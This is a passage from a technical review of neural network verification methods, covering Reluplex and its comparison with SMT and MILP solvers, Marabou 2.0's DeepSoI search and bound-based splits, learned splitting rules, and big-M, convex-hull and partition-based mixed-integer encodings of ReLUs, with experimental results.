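Reluplex differed from the SMT solvers in its arithmetic as well as its treatment of ReLUs. It uses floating-point numbers, whereas they used exact arithmetic. Katz and colleagues attribute the solvers' poor results to both the exact arithmetic and the lack of direct support for ReLUs.

A tenfold slowdown, the usual minimum for exact arithmetic, would not explain the difference in solving times in the table. Reluplex took 7 seconds on the fourth query, so a version ten times slower would have taken 70 seconds, whereas the SMT solvers did not finish in four hours. For exact arithmetic alone to explain the results on the last five queries, it would have to be at least 155 times slower on the hardest of them and 3,600 times slower on the easiest. Very long fractions might cause such a slowdown, but none of the published runs tests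 this.

The faster arithmetic also comes with a weaker guarantee, since Reluplex, unlike the SMT solvers, was not attempting exact proofs. After every 5,000 pivots, the Reluplex prototype substitutes its current values into the original equations and adds up the errors. If the total exceeds 10⁻⁶, it rebuilds the tableau from the original one. Most experiments needed no more than two repairs, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

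Gurobi is a better comparison in this respect because it also uses floating-point numbers, but the encoding Katz and colleagues used may have put it at a disadvantage. They described each ReLU with a pair of 0-or-1 variables for its phase and a very large constant M. Until Gurobi fixes the phase, its LP allows fractional values for these variables, so at b = 0 the output f can be as large as M/2, or 5,000 if M = 10,000. Bunel and colleagues present an encoding that replaces M with computed bounds on each ReLU's input. For bounds of −1 and 3, it limits f to 0.75 at b = 0, the same value as the triangle. Gurobi can tighten some constants automatically before it starts, so the size of the disadvantage is uncertain.

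The SMT solvers received even less information. Their encoding only sets f to b if b ≥ 0 and to 0 otherwise, without the unconditional constraints f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b.

Bound tightening may also explain some of the speedup. Katz and colleagues often observed that once Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, all the others were settled. They attribute this to the tighter bounds, not to the repair rules. A solver could tighten bounds in the same way but split on the first broken ReLU it finds instead of trying to repair it.

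The bounds are arguably a benefit of direct handling too. Because the solver records which variables form a ReLU, it can select the bounds worth computing and act on any that settle a phase. This is a fair argument for specialised solvers, and the Intel blog post presents the result in the same way, but it doesn't establish that postponing splits accounts for the time saved.

Running Reluplex with different thresholds would directly test how much the repairs affect its running time. With a threshold of 0, it would split on a broken ReLU immediately but keep the same arithmetic, bounds and back-jumping, so any difference in time from the usual version would be due to the repairs. Katz and colleagues report that a threshold of 5 worked well, but they give no times for other values.

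The bounds and the choice of splits also seem to affect speed a great deal. Bunel and colleagues report that changing how the verifier computes bounds, what kind of split it makes and where it splits made it almost two orders of magnitude faster than the earlier state of the art. So the 2017 comparison is good evidence that a solver designed for ReLU networks can be hundreds or thousands of times faster than a general-purpose one on such queries, but much weaker evidence that keeping each ReLU as one constraint produced the speed-up.

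### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues then used Reluplex to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Unlike the eight test queries, most of these required proofs of UNSAT. The table shows five of the ten. The times and splits are totals over all networks in the row, and the depth is the largest number of nested splits, averaged over those networks.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours | Splits | Depth |
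|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 | holds | 109.6 | 1,522,384 | 47 |
| The same property | 4 | time-out | | | |
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching: advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds | 7.8 | 52,080 | 22 |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 50.1 | 548,496 | 50 |
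| Large vertical separation after "weak left": advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11.1 | 116,697 | 69 |
| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | time-out | | | |

These networks had about 15 times as many hidden nodes as the largest that earlier tools had handled. The counterexample to the violated property confirmed a fault that engineers had already seen in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network. Finding it took more than 11 hours, so satisfiable queries aren't always as easy as the eight in the comparison.

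The depth was always far below 300, the number of ReLUs in each network. The Intel blog post contrasts 2²² with 2³⁰⁰ to show how much work Reluplex avoids. But 2²², about 4.2 million, still greatly overstates the work in that case, because most branches end early. Reluplex made an average of 1,240 splits per network for the property about an approaching intruder.

But a depth below 300 is not evidence for the repair rules in particular. Any verifier that checks the linear constraints and tightens its bounds after each split will also close many branches before splitting on every ReLU. A fair comparison requires the number of splits such a verifier would need on the same properties, which the 2017 results don't include.

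The number of splits varied greatly between properties. The property about a distant, slower intruder took an average of 37,131 splits per network, 30 times as many as the one about an approaching intruder. One likely reason is that its input region is larger. The property about an approaching intruder restricts all five inputs, with the distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and the intruder's direction within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, while the other property leaves both angles unrestricted. Wider input ranges give looser bounds, so more ReLUs remain undecided. Reluplex ran out of time on the property about strong turns, which covers almost every possible encounter. Katz and colleagues attribute this to both the large input region and the particular network.

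The robustness tests show the effect of region size more clearly, because the network and the central input stay the same. For one tested input, Reluplex proved that no change of up to δ in each coordinate could alter the network's advice.

| δ | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.025 | 221 |
| 0.05 | 1,331 |
| 0.075 | 4,344 |
| 0.1 | 14,560 |

Making the range ten times wider increased the time more than 2,400-fold, from a few seconds to about four hours. Reluplex treats each ReLU as one constraint in all five cases, so handling ReLUs directly doesn't prevent this rapid growth once the bounds leave many phases undetermined.

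Katz and colleagues also tried to prove global robustness, which concerns every possible input and not just those near a particular input, but they succeeded only on small networks. The query contains two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the changed input, so it has twice as many ReLUs and a much larger input region.

The 2017 prototype accepted only fully connected ReLU networks. Researchers have since extended the method. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, applies it to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

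The times above are out of date. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) reports tests of the PyRAT verifier on the ACAS Xu benchmark from VNN-COMP 2024, a competition for neural network verifiers. The benchmark had 186 properties and a limit of 116 seconds for each, whereas Reluplex had needed hours for several of its proofs. PyRAT did clearly better on this benchmark when it split the ranges of the five inputs than when it split on ReLUs.

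## How have later solvers made case splits rarer and cheaper?

Reluplex can alternate between repairing ReLUs and repairing linear constraints until it has to split. Each split also takes a lot of computation, because the active case needs the extra equation f = b. Later work addressed both problems, much of it in Marabou, an open-source verifier that began as a reimplementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes its second version.

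### One interface for many constraints

Marabou stores linear constraints separately from piecewise-linear ones, which become linear once the solver picks a case. Each type of piecewise-linear constraint has code that checks whether the current values satisfy the constraint, suggests repairs, derives tighter bounds and lists the cases. The search relies only on these operations, so a programmer can add an activation function without rewriting the search.

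The first version of Marabou supported only ReLUs and maxima. Version 2.0 also supports absolute values, signs, several other functions and user-written disjunctions. Supporting more types of constraint can by itself reduce the number of cases. The |x| network has two ReLUs and so four phase combinations, but a single absolute-value constraint describes the same function with two cases.

### A cost for violated ReLUs

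By default, Marabou 2.0 runs a procedure called DeepSoI at each node of the search tree instead of the Reluplex repairs. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) introduced DeepSoI in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*. The sum of infeasibilities is an older idea from convex optimisation, in which a solver minimises the total amount by which the current values violate the constraints.

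DeepSoI starts from the triangle relaxation. For a ReLU with input b and output f, the cost is

E = min(f − b, f).

The first term measures the distance from the active phase, where f = b, and the second measures the distance from the inactive phase, where f = 0. Neither term can be negative inside the triangle, and the smaller one is 0 exactly when f = ReLU(b). For example, if b lies in [−1, 3], the triangle allows b = 1 and f = 1.5, although the ReLU returns 1. The cost at this point is min(0.5, 1.5) = 0.5.

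The objective is a sum with one term for each ReLU, and a point in the relaxation where it equals 0 is a solution to the query. An LP solver can't minimise this sum directly because each term is the minimum of two expressions, but picking one of the two for every ReLU makes the sum linear. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues call such a choice a phase pattern. Picking a pattern changes only what the LP solver minimises. Every ReLU can still take any value in its triangle, so the choice is not a case split.

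### Searching over phase patterns

Suppose the |x| network has x in [−1, 3] and the query is whether the output z can be at least 2. The true solutions are x from 2 to 3, but the relaxation also allows x from 1 to 2. The table gives the cost for each phase pattern and its minimum over the relaxation.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Cost | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | (f₁ − x) + (f₂ + x) = z | 2 |
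| active | inactive | (f₁ − x) + f₂ = z − x | 0 |
| inactive | active | f₁ + (f₂ + x) = z + x | 3 |
| inactive | inactive | f₁ + f₂ = z | 2 |

DeepSoI takes its first pattern from the LP solution. If the LP returns x = 1, the first ReLU has a positive input and the second a negative one, so the solver minimises z − x. It reaches the minimum of 0 at, for instance, x = 2, and returns SAT without a split. From the worst pattern, whose minimum is 3, it could reach the same answer by flipping one ReLU and then the other, which lowers the minimum to 2 and then to 0.

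In larger networks the solver can't try every pattern, so it proposes random flips, one ReLU at a time. It always accepts a flip that lowers the cost. In the published experiments, it accepted a flip that raises the cost by Δ with probability exp(−10Δ), which is about 37% for an increase of 0.1 and about 1 in 22,000 for an increase of 1. Accepting some of these flips lets the search leave a pattern that no single flip improves. After a set number of rejected proposals, usually two in these experiments, the solver stops searching and splits.

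Each flip changes only the objective, so the LP solver can continue from its previous solution. The values also always satisfy the relaxation, so the solver cannot get stuck as Reluplex can, alternating between repairing ReLUs and restoring the linear constraints.

Wu, Isac and colleagues write that DeepSoI provably converges to a solution if one exists, but this is true only in the limit. As the number of proposals grows, the probability that the search has tried every pattern approaches 1, but at no guaranteed rate. A search that stops after two rejections may miss a solution, so the verifier still needs case splits to be complete.

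### Using the cost to choose a split

When the search fails, the solver can use the costs it has computed to choose a split. Each proposal flips a single ReLU, so the resulting change in the minimum cost indicates how much that ReLU matters. The solver keeps a score for each ReLU, called its pseudo-impact, which starts at 0. After each proposal, the flipped ReLU's new score is the average of its old score and the absolute change in the minimum cost. The solver splits on the ReLU with the highest score.

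In the example, flipping the first ReLU lowers the cost from 3 to 2 and gives it a score of 0.5. Flipping the second lowers the cost from 2 to 0 and gives it a score of 1, so the solver would split on the second. Fixing an influential ReLU should either bring the cost close to 0 or push it up until the branch has no solution. The scores are unreliable early on, so Marabou uses a fixed rule for the first few levels of the tree.

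### How much the search saves

Wu, Zeljić and colleagues tested DeepSoI on 990 queries covering 11 image-processing networks, each with 512 to 5,196 ReLUs. Every method had a one-hour limit per query.

| Method | Queries solved |
|---|---|
| Reluplex procedure, as implemented in Marabou | 263 |
| LP with the triangle relaxation, splitting at once | 463 |
| Gurobi with a mixed-integer encoding | 673 |
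| DeepSoI with the same splitting rule as the LP method | 711 |
| DeepSoI with pseudo-impact | 730 |

The comparison between 463 and 711 is the most informative because both methods start from the same bounds and choose splits by the same rule. One splits as soon as the LP's solution violates a ReLU, while the other first searches for a better solution. The 2017 tests of Reluplex had no such control, so this result is much better evidence that working on all the ReLUs together before splitting can save time.

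This doesn't show that the Reluplex repairs help, however, since the LP method makes no repairs and still solved 200 more queries than Reluplex. Part of the gap between Reluplex and the other two methods may come from the LP solver, because the LP method and DeepSoI used Gurobi, whereas the Reluplex procedure is tied to Marabou's own simplex code. On one traffic-sign network, Reluplex and DeepSoI both solved all 90 queries, but DeepSoI was about 4.7 times faster.

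The benefit also varied by network. On a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, splitting immediately solved 2 of 90 queries, while DeepSoI with the same splitting rule solved 70. On one traffic-sign network, both methods solved all 90 queries, but DeepSoI took 7,507 seconds and splitting immediately took 4,456. ERAN, a rival verifier, also solved more queries than DeepSoI when the time limit was below about 30 seconds. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues suggest that on easy queries, the time DeepSoI spends searching at each node may be better used for splitting.

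Another experiment varied the number of rejected proposals allowed before a split but kept the order of splits fixed. It used 360 queries and Marabou's own simplex code. The averages below cover only UNSAT queries that every setting solved.

| Rejections allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT queries solved | 192 | 199 | 196 | 204 | 203 | 207 |
| UNSAT queries solved | 91 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 90 | 89 |
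| Average nodes in the search tree | 12,948 | 12,712 | 6,122 | 5,586 | 6,404 | 8,948 |
| Average time in seconds | 97.75 | 129.0 | 83.6 | 108.1 | 137.0 | 187.8 |

Allowing three rejections instead of one halved the size of the search tree but saved only 14% of the time. Allowing four gave the smallest tree but took longer than allowing one. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues think the trees shrank because simplex derives new bounds during the search and reuses them later.

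DeepSoI helped most on satisfiable queries, where fast attack methods might have found the same counterexamples. To test this, Wu, Zeljić and colleagues took 120 cases in which AutoAttack, a leading attack program, had already found the smallest image change it could. DeepSoI found a smaller change in 53.3% of cases, with a median reduction of 22%.

### Splits as changes of bounds

Marabou 2.0 also makes each split cheaper. Adding an equation forces simplex to recompute its tableau from scratch, so Marabou adds all the equations it will need before the search begins. For y = max(x₁, x₂), it introduces two auxiliary variables:

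y − x₁ = a₁ and y − x₂ = a₂, with a₁ ≥ 0 and a₂ ≥ 0.

These constraints hold in both cases, because a maximum is never smaller than either of its arguments. What remains of the disjunction is

a₁ ≤ 0 or a₂ ≤ 0.

For example, if x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5, then y = 5, a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 0, so the second case holds. To split, the solver lowers the upper bound of a₁ to 0 in one case and the upper bound of a₂ to 0 in the other. The variable a = f − b that Isac and colleagues use for a ReLU works the same way.

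Changing the bounds doesn't alter the equations in the tableau. When the solver backtracks, it only has to restore the old bounds, so it no longer saves a copy of the tableau at every split. Wu, Isac and colleagues report that avoiding new equations cut simplex's running time by over 50%, a saving that doesn't require fewer splits.

### Marabou 2.0 against an early version

Wu, Isac and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications, including robot navigation and image recognition. Each run had one processor core and a one-hour limit, and Marabou 2.0 used no external LP solver. It was at least twice as fast on 428 queries (57%), and at least ten times as fast on 263 of these. It was slower on some of the other 317.

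Solving times on the robot navigation queries changed unevenly. Marabou 2.0 proved five queries unsatisfiable in 6 to 14 minutes each, while the early version could not finish any of them in an hour. The time for one satisfiable query fell from 1,763 seconds to 0.5, but for another it rose from 0.4 seconds to 35.8. Such swings are unsurprising on satisfiable queries because the time depends on how soon the search happens to reach a solution.

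These figures don't isolate the effect of DeepSoI or of faster splits, because the developers also made one preprocessing step about 60 times faster, added stronger methods for computing bounds and rewrote how the solver saves its state.

Marabou came second in the 2023 round of VNN-COMP, solving 594 queries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors and solved 721. That ranking is now three rounds old. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the seventh round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

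### Sign constraints and convolutional networks

The common interface made it possible to verify networks that mix ReLUs with other activations. Binarised networks use the sign function, which returns 1 when its input is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. Translating the whole network into a Boolean formula works only if every part is binary. Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, instead added the sign function to Marabou as one constraint with two phases:

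(b ≥ 0 and f = 1) or (b < 0 and f = −1).

If the current values violate the constraint f = sign(b), the solver sets f to the sign of b. A split changes only bounds, since f is constant in each phase. Simplex can't handle the strict inequality b < 0, so the solver uses b ≤ −ε for a small positive ε.

Amir and colleagues also derived a relaxation for an undecided sign constraint, a trapezoid that plays the same role as the triangle for a ReLU. In their example, the output is sign(3x + 1) + sign(2 − 4x), for x in [−1, 1]. Bounding each sign separately gives a lower bound of −2 on the output, and the trapezoids raise it to −8/9. The true minimum is 0, because 3x + 1 and 2 − 4x are never both negative.

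On 500 robustness queries for a fully binarised digit classifier, the choice of split mattered far more than the other optimisations. Marabou solved 458 when it split on sign constraints whose input range was roughly balanced around 0, and 218 when it halved the ranges of the network's inputs. Splitting inputs worked better for PyRAT on ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. The digit classifier has 784, so halving the range of one achieves little.

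Amir and colleagues then verified a partly binarised network for recognising clothes, and solved 203 of 300 queries within two hours each. The 138 proofs of UNSAT took 9 seconds on average, while the 65 counterexamples took 1,318 seconds, possibly because the repair rule changes only the output of a sign constraint, not its input, and so does little to help the solver find a counterexample.

*Conv-Reluplex* runs Reluplex, with its splitting procedure unchanged, on only the fully connected layers at the end of a convolutional network. It lets the features entering those layers vary by up to δ. If Reluplex finds a misclassified set of features, the method works backwards through the earlier layers to build an image. This backward step needs no case splits, because the output of each ReLU is already known and determines which linear constraint applies.

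An UNSAT answer from Conv-Reluplex therefore covers changes to features, not to pixels, and a small change to the image might still move the features by more than δ. In the experiments, retraining on the generated images raised accuracy on such images from 0% to 99.65%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94.98% to 94.89%. The results include no solving times, so they provide no evidence about how much computation splits take.

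### Learning which ReLU to split

A good split can close a branch immediately. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, give an example with x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [0, 1], where the query asks whether

−max(0, 2x₁) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) ≤ −0.5.

If the solver splits on the first ReLU, the inactive side requires x₁ ≤ 0. The second ReLU must then be inactive too, so the output is 0 and the branch is finished. If the solver splits on the second ReLU first, both branches still contain solutions and neither is finished.

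Verifiers usually choose splits by one fixed rule. Swisa and Katz instead used reinforcement learning, which improves decisions through rewards and penalties, to train a program that chooses splits in Marabou. At each node, the program receives each ReLU's bounds, phase, and scores under existing rules, along with general information such as tree depth. It then picks a ReLU to split on and the phase to try first.

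Swisa and Katz based the penalty for a split on the size of the subtree below it, because a fixed penalty for every split did not guide the training well. If k ReLUs are undecided, a full subtree has 2ᵏ − 1 splits, and the penalty is the fraction of these that the solver makes. With 10 undecided ReLUs, for example, a subtree with 31 splits gets a penalty of 31/1,023, or about 0.03. The program trained for 5,000 steps by imitating existing rules and then for 40,000 steps on its own, which took about two hours.

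Swisa and Katz tested it only on ACAS Xu, with one program trained for four safety properties and another for robustness on a single network. They compared it with three other rules: polarity, which prioritizes ReLUs with a balanced input range; BaBSR, which estimates how much a split would tighten the bounds; and pseudo-impact. All methods used pseudo-impact for the first three splits. Each time-out counts as one hour in the average times.

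| Splitting rule | Safety: solved of 170 | Safety: average seconds | Robustness: solved of 2,970 | Robustness: average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 147 | 693 | 2,848 | 328 |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 | 2,826 | 349 |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 | 2,794 | 377 |
| Pseudo-impact | 107 | 1,347 | 2,407 | 750 |

Swisa and Katz report that the learned program reduced average time by 5.88% to 56.20%, with the largest reduction relative to pseudo-impact, the weakest rule in this test. Compared with polarity, the fastest existing rule, it reduced average time by about 10% on the safety properties and 5.88% on robustness. On the safety properties, that saved about 3.7 hours in total over 170 queries, but training took two hours, so the method is mainly useful for someone with many queries about the same networks.

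It is also unclear why the learned program was faster. The abstract claims a substantial reduction in the average number of solver iterations, but polarity needed fewer iterations than the learned program in both tests, and BaBSR needed fewer on the safety properties.

The pseudo-impact splitting rule had solved the most queries in the DeepSoI experiments on image networks but did worst here, so a rule that works well on one kind of network may be a poor choice for another. Researchers can also change the splitting rule without changing how a verifier handles ReLUs. For example, *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) adds the same new rule to both Marabou and α,β-CROWN, although the two verifiers compute bounds very differently.

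## Can one set of linear or mixed-integer constraints describe both cases of a ReLU?

Linear constraints on only a ReLU's input and output cannot describe both cases exactly, but adding one variable that must be 0 or 1 makes this possible. A linear program in which some variables must be integers is called a mixed-integer linear program. A verifier can write the whole network in this form, without any "or", and give it to a general solver such as Gurobi.

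### The big-M encoding

Suppose a ReLU has output y and an input x between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0. The big-M encoding adds a binary variable z, which here is a switch and no longer the network's output, and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ x − l(1 − z), y ≤ uz.

If z = 1, the third inequality becomes y ≤ x, so y = x and the ReLU is active. If z = 0, the fourth becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0 and the ReLU is inactive. The "M" refers to the constants −l and u, which must be large enough that the inequality for the unused phase does not restrict y any further. A ReLU needs no binary variable if its bounds already determine its phase.

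Smaller constants give a tighter encoding. *SART* (2026), which proposes a way to use fewer binary variables, gives a version with a single constant M, the larger of |l| and |u|. It is also exact when z is 0 or 1, but looser before the solver has fixed z. For an input range of [−1, 3], it allows an output of up to 1.5 at x = 0, twice the maximum with separate constants.

With separate constants, the relaxed encoding is exactly as tight as the triangle relaxation. A mixed-integer solver begins by letting z take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an LP. The output y can then be as large as the smaller of uz and x − l(1 − z). As z grows, the first expression rises and the second falls, so y is largest where they meet, at z = (x − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value gives

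y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

which is the upper side of the triangle. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, give this proof of what they call a folklore result.

### The solver still splits

If the LP returns a fractional z, the solver usually has to branch into one subproblem with z = 0, where the ReLU is inactive, and one with z = 1, where it is active. Branching is therefore a case split done by the solver instead of the verifier, and n undecided ReLUs can still lead to 2ⁿ branches. This is why Gurobi timed out on ACAS Xu queries that it could not settle without branching.

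A mixed-integer solver can also avoid some branches by adding cuts. A cut is a linear inequality that every true solution satisfies but the current LP solution violates. Disjunctive programming gives a precise limit on what cuts can achieve for a single ReLU.

### The convex hull of both phases

Disjunctive programming, which Egon Balas pioneered, is the study of optimisation problems whose constraints contain "or". Each phase of a ReLU, together with the ranges of its inputs, defines a polyhedron, a region bounded by finitely many linear inequalities. The ReLU's graph is the union of the two polyhedra. Their convex hull, the smallest convex region containing both, is the tightest relaxation of the ReLU that an LP can describe.

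If a ReLU's input is a single variable, the hull is the triangle, and big-M achieves it. But most neurons receive a weighted sum of many inputs. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette et al., 2018) showed that big-M can then be much looser than the hull, because it considers only the sum and not the individual inputs.

Take y = max(0, x₁ + x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the big-M upper limits are

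y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 2(1 − z) and y ≤ 2z.

At the point (1, −1), the sum and the true output are both 0, but with z = ½ both limits equal 1, so the relaxed encoding allows y = 1. The convex hull allows only y = 0. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of points on the ReLU's graph. Because (1, −1) is a corner of the input square, only graph points at that corner can average to it, and the output there is 0.

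The hull isn't exact everywhere. At (0, 0) it also allows y = 1, because (0, 0) is halfway between (−1, −1), where the output is 0, and (1, 1), where it is 2. The hull improves on big-M most near the edges of the input region, and the improvement grows with the number of inputs. Anderson and colleagues generalise the example to any even number of inputs. With 100 inputs, each restricted to [−1, 1] and set alternately to 1 and −1, big-M allows an output of 50 where the hull allows only 0.

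### Describing the hull with extra variables

Balas's method describes the hull by giving each phase its own copy of the inputs. For a ReLU with inputs x, weights w and offset c, the constraints are

x = x⁰ + x¹,

w·x⁰ + c(1 − z) ≤ 0,

y = w·x¹ + cz ≥ 0.

The constraints multiply the original input range by 1 − z for x⁰, the copy for the inactive phase, and by z for x¹, the copy for the active phase. When z is 0 or 1, one copy must be 0 and the other equals x. When z is fractional, the constraints produce exactly the weighted averages that make up the hull. At (1, −1) with z = ½, each copy must stay between −½ and ½ in both coordinates, so both copies equal (½, −½) and y = 0.

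The copies make the problem much larger. In one network that Anderson and colleagues tested, a layer of 100 ReLUs receives 800 inputs. Big-M needs 100 continuous variables for that layer's outputs, while the method with copies needs 80,100.

### Describing the hull with inequalities

Anderson and colleagues removed the copies algebraically and obtained a description that uses only x, y and z. Let aᵢ and Aᵢ be the smallest and largest values that wᵢxᵢ can take. The hull encoding keeps y ≥ 0 and y ≥ w·x + c, and adds one upper limit for every subset I of the inputs:

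y ≤ Σ (wᵢxᵢ − aᵢ(1 − z)) over i in I, plus Σ Aᵢz over i not in I, plus cz.

The two-input example has four subsets.

| Subset I | Inequality | Limit at (1, −1) with z = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| neither input | y ≤ 2z | 1 |
| first input only | y ≤ x₁ + 1 | 2 |
| second input only | y ≤ x₂ + 1 | 0 |
| both inputs | y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 2(1 − z) | 1 |

The first and last rows are the big-M limits, and the third removes the false output. A ReLU with k inputs of nonzero weight has 2ᵏ such inequalities. Anderson and colleagues proved that none of them is redundant, so each ReLU in the layer with 800 inputs could need more than 10²⁴⁰ of them.

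The solver can add inequalities from this family as needed instead of listing them all. It starts with big-M, solves the LP and looks for the inequality that the solution violates most. The solution fixes x and z, so each input contributes one of two known amounts to the upper limit on y: wᵢxᵢ − aᵢ(1 − z) if it is in I, or Aᵢz if it is not. Choosing the smaller amount for each input gives the lowest limit and takes only k comparisons. If y is above this limit, the solver adds the corresponding inequality as a cut and solves the LP again. Otherwise, the solution satisfies every inequality in the family.

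Suppose the LP returns x = (1, −1), y = 1 and z = ½. The first input would contribute 1.5 inside I and 0.5 outside, so the solver leaves it out of I. The second would contribute −0.5 inside and 0.5 outside, so the solver puts it in I. The upper bound on y is then 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Since y = 1 exceeds this bound, the solver adds the constraint y ≤ x₂ + 1.

Every corner of this encoding's relaxed region has z equal to 0 or 1, which makes the encoding "ideal". An LP containing a single ReLU would therefore never need a branch. But a network built from ideal encodings need not be ideal, as Anderson and colleagues point out in the longer version of their work. Suppose two ReLUs both receive x in [−1, 3] and the network subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but the two separate hulls allow 0.75 at x = 0. A hull of the whole network's graph would exclude this value. However,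 verification is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can find violated inequalities for such a hull in general.

### Fewer branches, slower LPs

The total running time is roughly the number of branches multiplied by the time per LP. Tighter constraints reduce the number of branches but make each LP slower to solve, so they help only if they remove enough branches.

Anderson and colleagues measured both effects on two networks that recognise handwritten digits. For each of 100 images, they gave Gurobi 30 minutes to find the largest amount by which a wrong class could outscore the right one when each pixel changed by at most 0.1. The table gives results for the smaller network, and the average times include time-outs.

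| Encoding | Average seconds | Remaining gap between bounds | Times fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M with hull cuts | 174 | 0.53% | 81 |
| Big-M with Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 | 6.03% | 0 |
| Big-M without cuts | 1,800 | 125.6% | 0 |
| Hull with copied inputs | 890 | 1.26% | 6 |

Big-M timed out on every image without cuts and on 79 images with Gurobi's own cuts. The hull with copied inputs timed out on only 19, although its LPs are larger. Hull cuts were about seven times faster than Gurobi's cuts on average, so here the tighter relaxation saved much more time than it added.

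On the larger network, Anderson and colleagues measured only the bound that Gurobi reached before branching. Without cuts, Gurobi proved in 3 seconds that the wrong class could lead by at most 302. Hull cuts lowered this bound to 255 in 8 seconds. Gurobi's own cuts lowered it to 247 but took 613 seconds. With copied inputs, Gurobi could not solve even the first LP in 30 minutes. Proving robustness requires a bound below 0, so none of these methods came close to a proof without branching.

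### Grouping the inputs

In *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), Tsay, Kronqvist and colleagues developed encodings between big-M and the hull. They divide a ReLU's inputs into N groups, treat the weighted sum of each group as a single variable, and form the hull over these N sums. One group gives an encoding equivalent to big-M, and one group per input gives the full hull. Of the inequalities above, the encoding keeps only those whose subset I contains each group entirely or not at all. There are 2ᴺ of these, so four groups give 16 inequalities regardless of the number of inputs. Tsay and colleagues used an equivalent version with N extra variables per ReLU. Splitting a group always makes the relaxation strictly tighter.

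It also matters which inputs are grouped together. Suppose four inputs in [0, 1] have weights 1, 1, 100 and 100. If a group contains one small and one large weight, its sum depends almost entirely on the large one, and the encoding hardly constrains the other input. Tsay and colleagues therefore sort the inputs by weight and group similar weights. They concede that mixed groups work fairly well in this example, because the two large weights are in separate groups. But real neurons have far more inputs than groups, and in the experiments groups of similar weights worked better than random or deliberately uneven ones.

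Grouping also lets the solver use relations between inputs. Suppose two inputs are the outputs of earlier ReLUs that receive x and −x, with x in [−1, 1]. Each can reach 1, so the hull over their separate ranges allows a sum of 2, but the actual sum is |x|, which never exceeds 1. Solving an LP for the group's largest possible sum gives this limit of 1.

Tsay and colleagues tested robustness on digit images (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Each row of the table covers 100 problems, with a limit of one hour per problem. The table gives the number solved, followed by the average time in seconds on the problems that all three encodings solved.

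| Network and largest pixel change | Big-M | 2 groups | 4 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first network, 0.05 | 82 (199) | 92 (27) | 90 (52) |
| MNIST, first network, 0.075 | 30 (633) | 52 (140) | 42 (282) |
| MNIST, second network, 0.075 | 21 (667) | 36 (161) | 31 (306) |
| MNIST, second network, 0.1 | 1 (505) | 5 (135) | 5 (246) |
| CIFAR-10, first network, 0.007 | 99 (101) | 100 (26) | 99 (45) |
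| CIFAR-10, first network, 0.01 | 98 (119) | 100 (26) | 100 (45) |
| CIFAR-10, second network, 0.007 | 80 (301) | 95 (85) | 68 (929) |
| CIFAR-10, second network, 0.01 | 40 (744) | 72 (176) | 35 (1,041) |

In total, big-M solved 451 problems, the two-group encoding solved 552 and the four-group encoding solved 470. The four-group relaxation is tighter than the two-group one, but it was slower in every row, and on the second CIFAR-10 network it did worse than big-M. The solver settings differed slightly because Tsay and colleagues turned off Gurobi's own cuts only for the grouped encodings. They report that turning them off for big-M too helped on some problems and hurt on others.

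The best number of groups depends on the problem. In another test, Gurobi had to find the most damaging change to an image, not only decide whether a damaging one existed. On one CIFAR-10 network, it solved 62 of 100 problems with big-M, 69 with two groups and 85 with four. Performance began to decline at about seven groups. On an easy MNIST network, Gurobi solved every problem with all three formulations, but it took 84 seconds on average with four groups and 58 with big-M.

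Hull cuts can also be added to a grouped encoding, with the same compromise. Tsay and colleagues cite Botoeva and others, who found it best to add cuts at fewer than 0.025% of the branches.

*P-split formulation for neural networks* (Kjäll, 2024), a bachelor's thesis from Aalto University, found that every grouped encoding it tested was slower than big-M on both of its networks, even though each gave a tighter first relaxation. Kjäll trained the networks to predict the strength of concrete from eight ingredients, then used Gurobi to find the inputs with the highest predicted strength. One network had hidden layers of 64 and 32 ReLUs, and the other had hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32. Kjäll tried 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 groups, and eight groups took longest.

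Kjäll suggests that grouping works best when a network has a large input layer and only a few small hidden layers, as in the image experiments. This is plausible, but two networks trained on one dataset aren't enough to establish it. Kjäll also computed the group bounds with interval arithmetic, without the LPs that helped Tsay and colleagues, and notes that the implementation may not have been the most compact. The thesis is good evidence that a tighter relaxation doesn't guarantee a faster solution, but weaker evidence about which networks benefit from grouping.

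### Binary variables for only some ReLUs

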